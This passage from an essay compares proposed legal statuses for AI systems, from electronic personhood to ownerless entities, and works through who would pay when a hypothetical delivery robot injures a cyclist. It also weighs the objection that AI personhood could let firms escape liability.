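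Alexander and colleagues would consider legal identity only for advanced, humanlike systems that do not exist yet, and think the law should keep treating the chatbots of 2025 as objects. An AI system with legal identity could not have an owner. Presumably it would own property, earn money and pay for the harm it did, as an adult human does. They warn against giving AI systems a legal status like a company's as a first step, because a company cannot later become the kind of legal person a human is.

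They argue that the law has to make sense as a whole, and that it will stop doing so if people want to marry robots, leave them money or set them free while robots are still legally objects. This argument does not assume that AI systems can suffer. They already see signs of strain in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which a chatbot company claimed that users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words as speech. The judge answered that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

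Coherence seems too weak a reason to free a robot. A legislature could avoid the same contradictions by forbidding people to marry robots or leave them money, as Ohio's bill would. Alexander and colleagues also cite the legal status of slaves, a hybrid of person and object, as one that proved untenable. But a slave code that consistently treated human beings as cattle would have been worse, so inconsistency was not what made slavery wrong.

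| Proposed status | What the AI could do | What it would owe and own | Who would pay for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person | Perhaps deal with other people independently | Would owe damages and presumably own a fund | The robot, from its fund or insurance |
| Partial legal capacity | Make contracts for its user | Would owe and own nothing itself | The user |
| Legal actor | Act for its user within the law | Would owe obedience to certain laws and need own nothing | People and companies, as now |
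| Company without members | Decide what the company does | The company would owe and own everything | The company, until its assets ran out |
| Separable bundle, for an ownerless AI | Whatever its bundle allowed | Would answer claims in court and control some money | The AI, from whatever a court could seize |
| Middle class of three | Keep working unless there was good reason to stop it | Would probably own nothing | Its maker or operator |
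| Legal identity | Much of what an adult human can do | Would owe and own as a human does | The AI |

### A delivery robot in the cycle lane

Suppose a courier firm in a European city owns a delivery robot worth €5,000. The robot rolls off the pavement into a cycle lane. Nadia, a cyclist, swerves, falls and breaks her wrist, which costs her €40,000 in lost earnings and treatment.

Under ordinary product liability, the robot's maker has to compensate Nadia if the robot was defective, even if nobody was careless. Under the EU's new rules, a judge can presume a defect if Nadia shows that one is likely and that the technology makes it too hard for her to prove. If the robot turns out to mistake cyclists in dark clothes for shadows, she should get her €40,000. She could also sue the courier firm if it ignored earlier complaints.

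Courts can divide blame between several people or companies. In 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. It put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and neither side had to ask whether the car was responsible.

Nadia may get nothing if the robot was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect and the firm had looked after it properly. Alexander and colleagues think such gaps will become more common because AI systems, unlike dynamite, can do harm in ways that even their makers did not foresee. They still think lawmakers can manage for now with compulsory insurance and stricter rules for companies.

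Partial legal capacity could help Nadia. A court could compare the robot with a human courier, who would be careless if he stepped into a cycle lane without looking. The firm would then pay the full €40,000, as an employer pays for an employee's carelessness, and Nadia would not have to find a fault in the software. How much she gained would depend on the details, since German law, for example, lets an employer escape some claims by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

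Now suppose the robot belongs to one of Bayern's companies without members, and that company has €3,000 in the bank. If a court treats the program's carelessness as the company's own, Nadia can recover at most €8,000, including the money from selling the robot.

| | The robot was defective | The owner ignored complaints | Nobody finds a defect or a careless human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability and ordinary negligence | Maker pays €40,000 | Courier firm pays €40,000 | Nadia gets nothing |
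| Partial legal capacity | Maker pays €40,000 | Courier firm pays €40,000 | Courier firm pays up to €40,000 |
| Company without members | Maker pays €40,000 | Company pays up to €8,000 | Company pays up to €8,000 |

### Whether personhood lets people off

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that a new legal status for AI would help people escape responsibility. A firm could keep a robot's profits and leave the robot to pay its own debts. If the robot had no money, its victims could win a lawsuit and still receive nothing.

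Human beings have already used legal persons in this way. More than 20 governments tried to keep up the price of tin through the International Tin Council, which ran out of money in 1985 and left large debts. In 1989 the House of Lords decided that the Council's creditors could not recover these debts from the member states, because the Council was a separate legal person.

Nadia's accident supports the objection when the owner had ignored complaints, because a courier firm could cut what she recovers from €40,000 to €8,000 by moving its robots into companies without members. But the firm could do much the same today by putting each robot in an ordinary subsidiary, since shareholders do not usually pay a company's debts. Lawmakers have responded to this danger by requiring insurance for risky activities such as driving, rather than by abolishing companies. They could also make insurance a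 condition of any new status for robots. The European Parliament included both insurance and a new status on the same list.

The objection also depends on the assumption that making an AI responsible relieves somebody else of responsibility. Under Schirmer's proposal, the robot's carelessness instead becomes a reason for the firm to pay. Legal actors could likewise have duties while their makers kept all of theirs. The objection is therefore strong against having a robot pay from its own funds instead of its owner's, but it hardly applies to statuses that leave the owner liable.

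Some scholars think that denying AI any legal status could itself leave nobody responsible. According to AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. A court could threaten to take away the money or computing power a system needs to pursue its goals, whether or not the system is conscious. AI Frontiers admits that nobody yet knows how much legal incentives would influence an AI system, and that such rights could help a dangerous one become rich and powerful.

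Leibo and colleagues can fairly reply to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that when a system really has no owner, nobody is left to excuse from liability. But somebody released the system, and if victims could sue only the AI, people would have less reason to avoid releasing software that nobody controls. It would be safer to let victims sue both the AI system and whoever set it running.

### Which proposals create a third category

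Few of these proposals would produce something that is neither a person nor property. Electronic persons, companies without members and AI systems with legal identity would all be persons. The companion robots in Ning and Ding's middle category would still have owners, so they would be protected property, much like dogs.

Schirmer calls partial legal capacity a halfway status, but the AI systems he would give it to would still have owners. They would therefore fit the claim that everything is either a person or a thing someone owns. If their legal abilities make them partly persons, though, they would be exceptions to the claim that nothing is both.

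Legal actors are harder to classify as persons or things because the answer depends on the definition of a person. A legal actor is a person without rights if anything that can bear duties in its own name is a legal person, but a thing with duties if a person must also have rights. A thing with duties would be roughly the reverse of Pietrzykowski's non-personal subjects, which have a right but no duties.

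The AI system that can be sued looks most like a true third category, since it has no owner and need not have any rights. But if a court seized its €8,000 to pay Nadia, the judge might have to decide whose money it was. If the money belonged to the AI system, the system could own property, which is a large part of being a legal person. If it belonged to nobody, someone who got to the account before Nadia might claim it, just as a fisherman can claim a fish by catching it.
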